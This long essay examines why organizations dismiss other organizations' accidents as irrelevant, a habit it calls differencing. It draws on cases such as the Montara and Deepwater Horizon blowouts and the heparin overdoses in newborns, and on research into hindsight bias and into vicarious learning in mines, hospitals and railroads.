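The oil industry had a warning eight months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 21 August 2009, a well at the Montara platform off north-western Australia blew out, releasing oil and gas uncontrollably. The leak lasted about ten weeks, and the Montara Commission of Inquiry (2010) described it as Australia's third-largest oil spill.

American officials and oil executives heard about the Montara accident directly. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Offshore Energy Production* (2009) records a hearing on 19 November 2009 whose witnesses included Marvin Odum, the president of Shell Oil, and David Rainey, BP's head of exploration in the Gulf of Mexico. The president of SkyTruth, a small non-profit that tracks pollution with satellite images, also testified, and Montara was the first accident in SkyTruth's written testimony.

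Walter Cruickshank, deputy director of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, told the senators that there were "some differences between here and there". An Australian journalist sent his words the next day to PTTEP Australasia, the company that operated Montara, and they appear in its internal email *Response to government requested* (2009). Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate committee members trade barbs at OCS technology hearing* reports that Odum and Rainey both cited significant technological advances in offshore work. According to the partisan site Daily Kos, Rainey also opposed stricter safety rules that Cruickshank's agency had proposed, and testified that offshore drilling had proved "both safe and protective of the environment".

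Five months later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Learning lessons from major incidents*, a collection of summaries from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Within days, SkyTruth (2010) recalled the hearing, at which the regulator, Shell and BP had all praised their environmental records.

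Cruickshank's remark is close to a typical case of differencing. He knew of the earlier accident, compared it with conditions at home and stressed the differences. The rules on the two continents did differ, but rules are only part of what keeps oil in a well. *Montara Blowout* (offshoreenergy, 2010) reported on 5 February that submissions to the Australian inquiry had confirmed problems with the cement and the lack of a second barrier in the well. Drilling engineers in the Gulf could have checked their own wells for these physical faults without waiting for the inquiry to finish.

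The evidence about BP is thinner. Rainey made a general claim about safety in his testimony, but gave no reason why Montara would not apply to BP's wells. Nothing he said shows whether the people who designed and drilled Macondo had even considered the Australian accident. On his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, the retired American regulator Elmer Danenberger asks whether BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, could have prevented Macondo by following the Montara hearings and telling all their drilling staff what had gone wrong, though the hearings opened on 15 March 2010, only five weeks before the explosion. The case shows a regulator differencing in public, but only suggests that differencing contributed to the second blowout.

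Danenberger told the Australian inquiry that the Montara blowout "appears to have been entirely preventable if internationally accepted practices were followed", according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). A careful drilling manager would check whether the company's own crews follow those practices, but a complacent one would assume that they do and take this as a reason to stop thinking about Montara.

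### Overdoses in newborns

One hospital case looks like differencing but probably was not. In September 2006, nurses at Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis gave six newborns the blood thinner heparin at 1,000 times the intended strength, and three of them died. The nurses usually used a weak solution of 10 units per millilitre to keep the babies' intravenous lines clear. According to PSNet's *Vial Mistakes Involving Heparin*, similar-looking vials of 10,000 units had gone into the dispensing cabinet drawer that normally held the weak ones. *Preemie deaths prompt special heparin caution* (2006) adds that five nurses made the mistake, that an experienced technician had filled the cabinet, and that the hospital had improved its medication safety system in 2001 after overdoses in two children.

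Other hospitals received several warnings. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, published one on 21 September 2006. Patient Safety Solutions' *1000-fold heparin overdoses back in the news again* (2007) quotes its statement that "similar medication errors could probably happen in most hospitals", which anticipated the excuse that Methodist was unusual. A pharmacists' society urged hospitals to examine their systems critically. In February 2007 the manufacturer, Baxter, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a joint alert. *Baxter and FDA warned of heparin risk in 2007* (2008) reprints the alert's explanation that the labels of both heparin strengths were mostly shades of blue.

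On 18 November 2007 staff at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles made almost the same mistake as in Indianapolis with three patients, including the newborn twins of the actor Dennis Quaid. This time the patients apparently suffered no lasting harm. In *Statement of Michael L. Langberg, MD, Chief Medical Officer, Regarding Heparin*, Langberg apologized for "a failure to follow our standard policies and procedures". Cedars-Sinai had a good reputation for patient safety, but there is no record of anyone there dismissing the Indianapolis accident on the grounds that their own staff were more careful. Patient Safety Solutions attribute the continuing danger to old stock, which many hospitals were still using up after Baxter had begun to make the packages more distinct.

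A clearer example of the attitude Woods described came after the Los Angeles error. In a letter the *Los Angeles Times* printed under the heading "Overdose at Cedars-Sinai", a nurse with more than 35 years of experience said she was appalled, because having two nurses check heparin was "a basic nursing skill". The check was long-established practice, but a reader who accepted her account would conclude that the accident could happen only where nurses lacked basic skills, and would have no reason to look at the vials. Patient Safety Solutions considers double checks a weak protection, since people in many industries miss 10 per cent or more of errors when they check someone else's work.

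Preliminary results of a Canadian survey, published by ISMP Canada, show that 90 per cent of the 195 respondents kept heparin in patient care areas. Of these, 55 per cent had no safeguards against confusing different strengths. Many hospitals whose staff might have thought of Indianapolis as exceptional were probably in much the same position.

Some hospitals did look for lessons in others' accidents. *Safety in NICU* (2007), a post on the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center blog Not Running Hospital, reports that staff at the Boston hospital already thought they had a very good plan for preventing heparin errors, but added further safeguards for the smallest babies after the Los Angeles case. Heparin errors continued elsewhere, and in 2008 Patient Safety Solutions reported that 14 to 17 newborns had received the drug at about 100 times the expected concentration.

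### Is dismissal easier in medicine?

Differencing should be easier in medicine than in aviation, because two patients with the same diagnosis may differ in age, weight, other illnesses and much else, while two aircraft of the same model are nearly identical. Doctors can sincerely attribute a death elsewhere to the patient's condition, and the harm from an error often resembles the harm from disease. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received heparin by mistake overnight and began to bleed. Staff first considered a haemorrhage and found the medication error only several hours later, and the patient died. If the staff treating a patient can take hours to find an error, people at another hospital who hear only that a sick patient bled to death can easily miss it.

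Drug Topics' *Caution* notes that small hospitals lack the staff for the double checks that large ones use. This difference is real, but it changes the remedy more than it changes the danger. A small hospital can still keep concentrated heparin off the wards, as some hospitals had already done.

Hospitals repeated the heparin mistake even though every newborn was at risk from the same vials and no feature of a particular baby could explain it. This counts against the idea that variety among patients prevents learning. Differences between patients probably make it easier to dismiss accidents that involve a diagnosis or a difficult operation, where the patient's condition affects the result. They matter much less for accidents with drugs and equipment that hospitals buy from the same manufacturers.

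### Which differences mattered

Most of the claimed differences were real. The weakest was the suggestion that training had prepared American pilots for an MCAS failure, when nobody had properly trained them for one. The idea that only Japan had underestimated its earthquakes was also wrong, as an earthquake in Virginia soon showed.

Most of the excuses were true but did not address what caused the accident. Fukushima's reactors were old, but newer plants could also have generators in places that might flood. RBMK reactors were unlike the one at Three Mile Island, but RBMK operators could misjudge a situation just as badly. The Gulf of Mexico had its own regulator, but a well there still needed sound cement and more than one barrier.

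Some differences did matter. Western reactors were much less vulnerable to the kind of explosion that destroyed Chernobyl. In medicine, the best example is replacing heparin with salt water for flushing ordinary intravenous lines, which Cedars-Sinai did only after the overdoses, according to Patient Safety Solutions. A hospital that had done this before 2006 and kept no concentrated heparin on its wards could fairly have said that the Indianapolis accident would not happen there in the same way.

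An organization may share the management failings that led to another's accident even if the same accident could not happen there. *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, by Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, compared twelve disasters and serious incidents, including a refinery explosion, a walkway collapse and the loss of Columbia. They found very similar weaknesses in leadership, safety culture and oversight, but after most of the events people applied the lessons only within the industry concerned. Part of the similarity comes from the choice of cases, because the researchers favoured accidents whose investigators had looked closely at organizational failings. The comparison is good evidence that the same failings can occur in very different industries, but it doesn't show how common they are in accidents generally.

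## Why do organizations do it?

If very different accidents grow out of the same management failings, people should find something familiar in most accident reports. Researchers have proposed several reasons why they often don't. Some concern how individuals judge other people, and psychologists have tested these in experiments, mostly with students. Others concern budgets, lawyers and how investigators write reports. These apply more directly to organizations, but the evidence for them comes mainly from case studies and practitioners' experience.

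### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, though for most of them this was false. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, reports that students who had not been told how the war ended gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Being told that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate of their chances from 21 to 38 per cent. Over all the events, being told an outcome raised its estimated likelihood by an average of about 11 percentage points.

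The supposed outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. Those told of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as the most relevant in the account, while those told of a Gurka victory thought it fairly unimportant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Knowing that an accident happened probably makes the missed warnings stand out to readers of the report in the same way.

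Fischhoff's students judged likelihoods, but Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge conduct, using an invented case about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris dammed the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year. One group of Stanford students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, and only 6 of 25 voted to hire the operator. The other students heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and the river had flooded a bakery, and 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held that the city should have hired one. The judge warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but they were just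 as likely to fault the city.

Kamin and Rachlinski assigned students to the groups at random, so about three quarters of the trial group would presumably have gone without an operator too. If so, at least about a third of that group condemned the city for a choice they would have made themselves. People make a similar mistake in differencing when they see carelessness in a decision they might easily have made. The samples were small, though, and a trial encourages people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting.

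Professionals make the same kind of judgement about their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to assess the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to PSNet's summary (2011), the reviewers were about 30 per cent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. These reviewers resemble the readers of real accident reports much more closely than students do.

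Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021 and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. But evidence for hindsight bias also comes from studies with other materials. The Jury Expert describes a study by Hastie and colleagues in which people who did not know the outcome put the chance of an accident at 34 per cent on average, and people who knew it had happened put it at 59 per cent.

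Hindsight bias does not by itself lead to differencing, and it could have the opposite effect. People who run a drawbridge have more reason to hire an operator if they come to believe that floods at drawbridges are likely. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. Outcome bias is more relevant to differencing, because readers can easily believe that they are not careless themselves. Woods and Cook described people going from "they were careless" to "we are different", but none of these experiments tested that step, and nobody asked the anaesthesiologists whether they might have treated the patient in the same way.

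### Protecting oneself

People may also have a motive for seeing others as different. An accident is alarming to anyone who does the same job, but less so if the people involved were unusually reckless. Psychologists have studied a related idea called defensive attribution, that people assign blame partly to protect themselves. According to Wikipedia's *Defensive attribution hypothesis*, Kelly Shaver described accidents to volunteers in 1970 and varied whether the people in the stories resembled them. The volunteers assigned less responsibility to people who were more like them. A plausible reason is that they would want leniency if they ended up in the same position.

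This fits differencing in one respect, since people find it easier to condemn those who seem unlike them. But Shaver set the degree of similarity himself and measured blame, whereas in differencing people decide for themselves how similar they are. So his experiment does not show that a frightening accident makes people play down what they have in common with its victims. It also suggests that seeing a likeness may not help much, because people who see themselves as similar to those involved might attribute the accident to bad luck and learn as little from it as people who blame someone unlike them.

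Jerry Burger's 1981 meta-analysis combined 22 studies of defensive attribution, but the idea does not hold in every test. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 students to assign responsibility for four traffic accidents and found no support for Shaver's claim in the planned test. Only later, unplanned analyses gave results consistent with it. This is weak support, because researchers who search their data again after a failed test often find something that fits.

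The idea that people at work dismiss other organizations' accidents to protect themselves rests more on intuition than on experiments. The ESReDA guidelines point out that safety staff and other workers have often spent many years in their profession, and find it threatening to be told that some of their basic beliefs about it are wrong. The guidelines also describe denial, the conviction that "it couldn't happen to us", as a way to avoid the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. For example, an engineer who believes their plant is safe, and then learns that a similar plant has exploded, can remove the conflict by deciding that the plants are not similar.

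However, similarity alone does not determine how people react. Insler and Carey were both American airline pilots who led unions, yet they disagreed about whether American training was enough protection against an MCAS failure.

### Seeming unique

People also overestimate how unusual their own situation is, even when there has been no accident to feel defensive about. In the working paper *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) report preliminary findings on this from information technology projects. They contacted 365 organizations, of which 34 had suitable records and agreed to share them. They asked the leaders of 219 completed projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

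Projects whose leaders gave higher ratings had larger cost overruns. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points larger, so projects rated ten went over budget by about 45 points more than those rated one. The ratings had no clear relation to delays or benefits, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data on benefits for only 38 projects. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), a magazine article on the same research, reports that 37 per cent of the projects rated ten had extreme overruns, of more than 75 per cent. In the working paper, this figure is an estimate from a statistical model fitted to all the projects with cost data, not a count of actual overruns.

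The researchers also checked whether the projects were really unique. They compared the 59 that leaders had rated seven or higher with 6,219 others, and for each one found a similar earlier project in the same organization or industry. One leader had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. His company had already installed the package at almost 1,000 other locations, but never in that country. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this mistake "localism bias", the tendency to assume that what is new locally is new everywhere.

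This is the closest evidence to differencing, because the leaders were comparing their own work with other people's and most of them worked in ordinary companies. But they rated their projects after the projects had ended, and someone who has badly overspent has a good reason to say that no other project was comparable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out statistically, but argue that the feelings of uniqueness probably came before the overruns, since leaders also gave higher uniqueness ratings to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design. Those features do not show which came first, so the magazine article goes too far when it calls the bias the cause of the overruns.

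The search for earlier projects can also mislead, because researchers who use a loose standard of similarity can find a match for almost anything among more than 6,000 candidates. Even two projects with the same description may differ in whatever made one of them expensive.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why a person's own case seems special by contrasting an inside view with an outside view. People who take the inside view forecast from the details of their own case, while those who take the outside view start from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and several colleagues once planned a textbook that they expected to finish in about two years. He then asked the group's only experienced member how long such books usually took. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell the story, this colleague could not recall one that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40 per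 cent of groups never finished. The group discussed this for a few minutes and then carried on as before, and the book took eight years.

To the people in the story, other groups' experience seemed unreal beside a plan they knew in detail. Nobody listed reasons why their own book would be quicker. A plant manager is in a similar position, knowing every alarm and every good operator at home but knowing the other plant only from a summary, so the manager's own safeguards come to mind much more easily than the other plant's, which may have been just as good on paper.

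Training can strengthen managers' habit of seeing their projects as unique. The Project Management Institute, the largest professional body in its field, includes the word "unique" in its definition of a project. Managers can also make the claim deliberately, since a project that sounds new may attract money more easily. By contrast, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, NASA's leaders during the Apollo program objected to people who saw the moon landings as exceptional, and insisted that the basic knowledge and technology already existed.

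### From one person to a group

Most of this research is about individuals, and applying it to an organization requires a further assumption. A group could correct its members' mistakes. For example, one engineer who remembers a similar alarm failure may be enough to stop a meeting from dismissing an accident elsewhere. But groups can also make a bias worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite research by Buehler and others in which groups gave more optimistic estimates of how long a task would take than individuals did, apparently because groups concentrate on planning for success, though that finding concerns schedules rather than accidents. In the hindsight bias experiment that Kamin and Rachlinski published in 1995, each student decided alone, and nobody yet knew how group discussion affected the bias.

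Rank also matters. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) argues that "command and control" leadership, which is common in hazardous industries, emphasizes obedience to rules and discourages people from asking questions or speaking up. The argument is based partly on a study led by Charles Cowley, a co-author of the paper. If this is right, a senior manager's personal opinion that "we operate differently" can become the organization's position without anyone testing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because people at every level of the plant with the clean-room fire had reached the narrow view.

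### The price of seeing a likeness

An organization can have good reasons to emphasize differences even if nobody in it is biased. If the refinery manager from the first example accepts that the tank overflow could happen at home, someone has to test the gauges and alarms, and perhaps take a tank out of service. Writing that the competitor's pumps were older requires none of this. Under production pressure, the easier answer is attractive, and the manager may never have to defend it, because major accidents are rare. The ESReDA guidelines make a similar point about denial. Questioning how an organization understands its own work is expensive, which can encourage people not to look too closely at warnings.

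This is a convincing motive, but there is little direct evidence of how often it leads to differencing rather than delay. Organizations can also refuse or fail to act for reasons other than thinking the accident irrelevant. In a Swedish railway study described by ESReDA, almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no corrective action. The main reasons people gave in interviews were that the recommendation fell outside their organization's responsibilities or was too vague to act on.

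Fear of liability can discourage a company from writing down its similarities to another company that had an accident. Police may seize a company's incident records after an accident, and the records may show that managers knew of a danger and had not yet dealt with it. The ESReDA guidelines warn that lawyers may therefore advise a company not to set up a system for learning from incidents, or to play down how well it works. The same reasoning applies to accidents at other companies. A written warning that "this could happen here" may look damning in court if nobody acted on it, whereas a list of differences looks like evidence of a considered decision.

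The drawbridge experiment suggests that companies are right to worry, since most of the people who knew about the flood found the city negligent. Yet Kamin and Rachlinski expected organizations facing such harsh judgements to spend more on safety than the risk justified. Companies could react either by fixing a problem or by avoiding written knowledge of it, and the choice probably depends on cost. A company can be expected to make a cheap fix, but it has more reason to avoid such knowledge when the fix would take years and a great deal of money.

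Fear of legal consequences is also one reason companies do not share investigation findings with outsiders, according to Wood and colleagues. When companies do share findings, lawyers may have shortened them, leaving too little detail for outsiders to see similarities to their own operations.

### Reports that hide the likeness

Even a reader who wants to learn may see only differences because of how investigators wrote the report. Wood and colleagues give the example of a leak that investigators attributed to a failed pump seal. The finding leaves out how the company maintained, inspected and operated the pump, and whether the pump suited the job. Someone at a plant with another type of pump can truthfully say that the finding does not apply. If the report had explained that the company had postponed inspections to save money, far more plants would have had something to check.

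Investigations that stop at operator error also make an accident easier to dismiss. If a report's only cause is that a worker skipped a step, every manager whose workers usually follow the procedure has a reason to set the report aside. The ESReDA guidelines connect such findings with the "bad apple" model, the belief that a mature system would work well if not for a few careless people. The guidelines add that managers may prefer technical fixes because organizational explanations draw attention to their own responsibility. The organization that had the accident can therefore make it look more unusual than it was, and managers at other organizations who read the report have little reason to object.

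Many reports also lack the detail needed for a careful comparison. According to ESReDA, they may omit facts, leave the order of events unclear or describe the circumstances superficially, and people who report an incident tend to present their own actions favourably. Any description of a complex system for outsiders also leaves out some context. Readers are often left with the company's name, the country and the make of the equipment, which are the easiest features to use as differences.

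Lessons from other organizations' accidents can be hard to find, even in public databases. Wood and colleagues note that these databases sort information in different ways, may not be searchable in the reader's language, and mostly contain narrow technical lessons. A safety officer who wants to know whether several seemingly unrelated leaks had the same management cause may have to read every report and guess at what the investigators left out.

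Poor reports cannot explain every failure, though. Wood and colleagues name four recent chemical accidents in which companies had not applied lessons that were already public. They include the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas, where the earlier lessons concerned the contamination of ammonium nitrate, and the 2016 accident at BASF's Ludwigshafen site, where they concerned hot work, such as welding or cutting near flammable material. Most of these lessons were also in safety standards, so companies did not need to search a database for them. Wood and colleagues do not show whether managers at these sites had read about the earlier accidents and decided that their own plants were different.

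## Do organizations learn from others' accidents all the same?

Management researchers have searched the records of mines, railroads, banks and hospitals for vicarious learning, meaning a change in an organization's conduct or results that follows from other organizations' experience. Most of them have found some, so organizations don't always dismiss each other's accidents. But the effects are often small, and part of the improvement may come from regulation or fear of penalties rather than from anyone studying an accident.

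### How researchers infer learning from death rates

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. The surgeons were taking up a new kind of bypass operation, performed while the heart was still beating. The researchers had usable records of 6,516 operations and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened about 3 per cent of the time.

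For each operation they added up the surgeon's own earlier successes and failures, and the earlier successes and failures of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then fitted a model of this form:

log odds of death = patient's risks + surgeon + hospital + date + b₁ × own successes + b₂ × own failures + b₃ × colleagues' successes + b₄ × colleagues' failures

The odds of death are the patient's chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The terms before b₁ make the comparison fair. The patient's risks include age and diabetes. The surgeon and hospital terms account for lasting differences in skill, so that a surgeon who was always good isn't mistaken for one who learned quickly, and the date accounts for equipment that improved for everyone. If b₄ is negative, a surgeon's patients were less likely to die after colleagues had lost more patients, which the researchers take as a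 sign of learning. They estimated b₄ at −0.0354, so each death among colleagues' patients was associated with a fall of about 3.5 per cent in the odds of death.

They also expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much experience typically varied.

| Earlier experience | Results when it was one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own successes | 46 per cent better |
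| Surgeon's own failures | 76 per cent worse |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change |
| Colleagues' failures | 37.5 per cent better |

The evidence on colleagues' failures is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and researchers usually require 5. Still, it is awkward for Woods and Cook, who thought that people who blame a failure on someone else's carelessness would see no lesson in it for themselves. KC and colleagues start from the same habit of blaming others but predict the opposite. In their view, surgeons who believe that a colleague's patient died because of something the colleague did will also believe that they can avoid doing it, and will try to find out what it was. When their own patient dies, they are more likely to blame bad luck or a difficult case. The death records fit this explanation but do not show what any surgeon thought,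 or even which colleagues' cases they knew about.

The colleagues in this study all worked at the same hospital. To rule out changes that affected all hospitals at once, the researchers also added failures at other hospitals to the model and found no significant effect. This check is the part of the study most relevant to learning between organizations. Its result is consistent with surgeons dismissing deaths at other hospitals as irrelevant, but equally consistent with their never hearing about them.

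### Coal mines

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, analysed fatal accidents in American coal mining from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that organizations learn from other organizations' disasters as well as their own. According to a news release from his university, BYU, the sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, and a mine that had a fatal accident was about 85 per cent less likely to have another during the next two years. This effect then faded and was gone after about five years. At other mines in the country, the risk fell by only 2.5 to 3 per cent.

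On these figures, a weak response to other mines' accidents can save more lives across the industry than a mine's strong response to its own. A mine's own accident has about thirty times as much effect on it as an accident elsewhere, which seems to support Woods, but the smaller effect reaches every mine in the country. The sample averages about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 per cent reduction everywhere would prevent roughly one a year. Madsen estimates that any given mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years. An 85 per cent reduction at one such mine, even if permanent, would therefore prevent only about one accident every 300 years.

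Madsen could not tell from his data why or how mines learned. According to BYU, he thinks deaths elsewhere remind people that mining is dangerous and that they should pay attention to the safety procedures they already have. If he is right, accidents fell without anyone at the other mines comparing causes. Managers could tell their crews to be careful that month and still believe that the accident had come from a kind of roof or machine their own mine did not have. Such a reminder should also wear off, and Madsen was surprised by how quickly mines forgot even their own accidents. He points to staff turnover, which is 37 per cent a year in the industry. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) summarizes other work, by Pamela Haunschild and two colleagues, that found a similar pattern. After a serious error, organizations concentrated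 on safety at the expense of efficiency and innovation, and later went through a period of forgetting.

### What else could lower the accident rate

An accident can make other organizations safer even if nobody in them learns from it. For example, legislators may pass a new law, or owners may become afraid of lawsuits. In Madsen's data, the benefit to other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which BYU attributes to increased regulation.

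Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, make the strongest case for an explanation other than learning. They studied American mines from 2000 to 2014 and defined a disaster as an accident that killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, the fatality rate at other mines in the same state was 83 per cent below the usual level, and the rate of less severe accidents was 17 per cent below it. These mines also produced 11 per cent less coal per hour of work, and the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 per cent. The 83 per cent figure calls for some caution because only five mines in the data had a disaster.

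Gowrisankaran and colleagues argue that public outrage after a disaster leads owners of nearby mines to expect heavier penalties if they have an accident too, so they give up some output for more safety. Managers could therefore make their mine safer even if they were certain that the disaster held no lesson for them. The researchers found no increase in inspections at the other mines, so inspectors probably did not cause the change. They allow that a disaster may also make managers and workers think an accident is more likely at their own mine, which would be the opposite of differencing. Accident rates cannot show how much of the change came from fear of penalties and how much from fear of an accident.

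Gowrisankaran and colleagues also disagree with Madsen about a mine's own accidents. They found 14 per cent fewer minor accidents at a mine after a death there, but no significant change in severe ones, although government inspections and penalties increased. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, but the disagreement is large enough to leave the figure of 85 per cent unsettled.

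The usual statistical model may also show learning where there was none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test with simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of failure, whatever had happened before. The researchers related failure to running totals of past successes and past failures, as many studies do. In most of 1,000 such data sets, past failures seemed to make later ones less likely, and the result was statistically significant.

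This happens because the attempts fall into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the running total of successes is always highest when the failure comes, so past successes appear to raise the risk. Over the whole data set, however, successes accumulate while the real risk stays the same. The model can fit both facts only if past failures appear to lower the risk. Running totals also make standard significance tests unreliable, because the totals drift upwards instead of varying around a fixed level.

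The same problem appeared with real records of 41,704 liver transplants. Under the usual model, past deaths appeared to protect later patients, but the apparent effect was about twice as large in random data. The researchers then applied a method based only on recent operations to more than 111,000 transplants and found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient was slightly more likely to die within a day when the previous patient at the same centre had done so.

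*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists prominent studies of railroads, rocket launches and heart surgeons as using similar models, but does not claim to refute them, since their other variables may reduce the problem. The problem cannot explain the finding that surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it biases results in the opposite direction. It should also distort findings about other people's failures less, since a death in one surgeon's operating room does not mark the end of a stretch in colleagues' records. But the unreliable significance tests remain a concern, especially for the borderline result on colleagues' failures.

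### When people learn more from others

Organizations seem to learn more from failures close to home. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that failures and near-failures in an American commercial bank's local market improved its chances of survival more than those elsewhere. This was true whether they happened at other banks or at thrifts, which are savings institutions. The surgeons responded to deaths in their own hospital but not to deaths elsewhere, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that public attention to a mining disaster was concentrated near the mine.

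Woods would expect this, because people have fewer differences to point to when the other bank is across the street. But people also hear more about a nearby failure, may know someone involved, and often answer to the same regulator. To separate these effects from the effect of similarity, researchers would need cases in which distance and similarity don't go together, such as two distant plants with identical equipment. The heparin overdoses are one such case. Hospitals in Indianapolis and Los Angeles used the same vials, and Cedars-Sinai, the Los Angeles hospital, had not prevented the error after more than a year of warnings.

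How much an organization learns from others' accidents also depends on its own record. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Baum and Dahlin studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate it considered acceptable. When the two were far apart, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads' operations and accidents. Railroads close to their aspiration level tended to refine what they already did.

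This partly fits Woods's idea that success makes people complacent, since a railroad meeting its target has little reason to look elsewhere. But Baum and Dahlin describe performance away from the target in either direction, which includes railroads much safer than they expected to be. If success always led people to dismiss outside evidence, those railroads should have learned the least from others.

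The surgeons' records suggest that people learn more from others' failures when they have had failures of their own. In one version of the model, KC et al. let the effect of colleagues' failures vary with the surgeon's own. For a surgeon who had not yet lost a patient, the deaths of colleagues' patients made no clear difference. The estimated effect became more favourable with each patient the surgeon had lost. Perhaps surgeons who had lost no patients thought they were different from their colleagues, but they may simply have had less room to improve.

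Larger failures also seem to teach more, though the evidence mostly concerns organizations' own failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 rocket launches by companies and governments in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They found that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail again. They also estimated that after a year organizations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failure but 34 per cent of what they had learned from success, and that near misses and small failures taught them little. Desai gives NASA's weak response to the Atlantis foam loss as an example in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

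KC and colleagues suggest that organizations might also learn more from large failures because they are more likely to fire managers after a large failure than after a small one, and the replacements have no need to defend the old decisions. If so, severity should have less effect on how much other organizations learn from the accident, since nobody there loses a job over it.

In the most recent study, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to American freight railroads in the same period, 1975 to 2001. They found that the railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, the reverse of what Madsen found in coal mines. But the railroads learned from others through recommendations from outside agencies that had investigated particular accidents, and through regulations that followed from wider patterns of accidents. Dahlin and Baum conclude that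 "failures are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

They found that regulation was part of how the railroads learned, which complicates the usual view that researchers must rule out regulation before they can speak of learning. The finding also weakens the study as evidence against differencing, because a railroad that changes its brakes on a regulator's orders becomes safer even if everyone there still thinks the original accident could only have happened to a competitor.

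### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

All these studies measure results, not the reasons people give for dismissing an accident, and an average improvement can hide very different reactions. In Madsen's coal mines, the fall of 2.5 to 3 per cent could mean that every mine became slightly more careful, or that about one mine in thirty reacted as strongly as if the accident had been its own while the rest dismissed it. The case studies of differencing would be misleading if every mine had responded a little, but quite typical of the industry if most had dismissed the accident.

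Even if every mine improved, some people could still have been differencing, because Woods's definition includes those who respond with a narrow fix, and such a fix may be enough to prevent the same kind of accident.

A lack of improvement is just as ambiguous, because organizations may not have heard of the accident or may have been right that it did not apply to them. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* adds that people see a biased sample of other organizations, because many failed ones have disappeared and the business press prefers to write about success. Managers who study only the survivors can draw false lessons even if they never dismiss another organization's failure as irrelevant.

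A direct test would have to follow the same accident report into many organizations. Researchers would record who read it and what those readers wrote about whether it applied to them, before the outcomes were known. Independent engineers who had not seen these answers would then inspect each site for the conditions that caused the accident. Differencing would have occurred where a site had those conditions but people there dismissed the report because of other differences. Researchers could then check whether those sites made fewer repairs than sites with the same conditions where people had accepted the warning.

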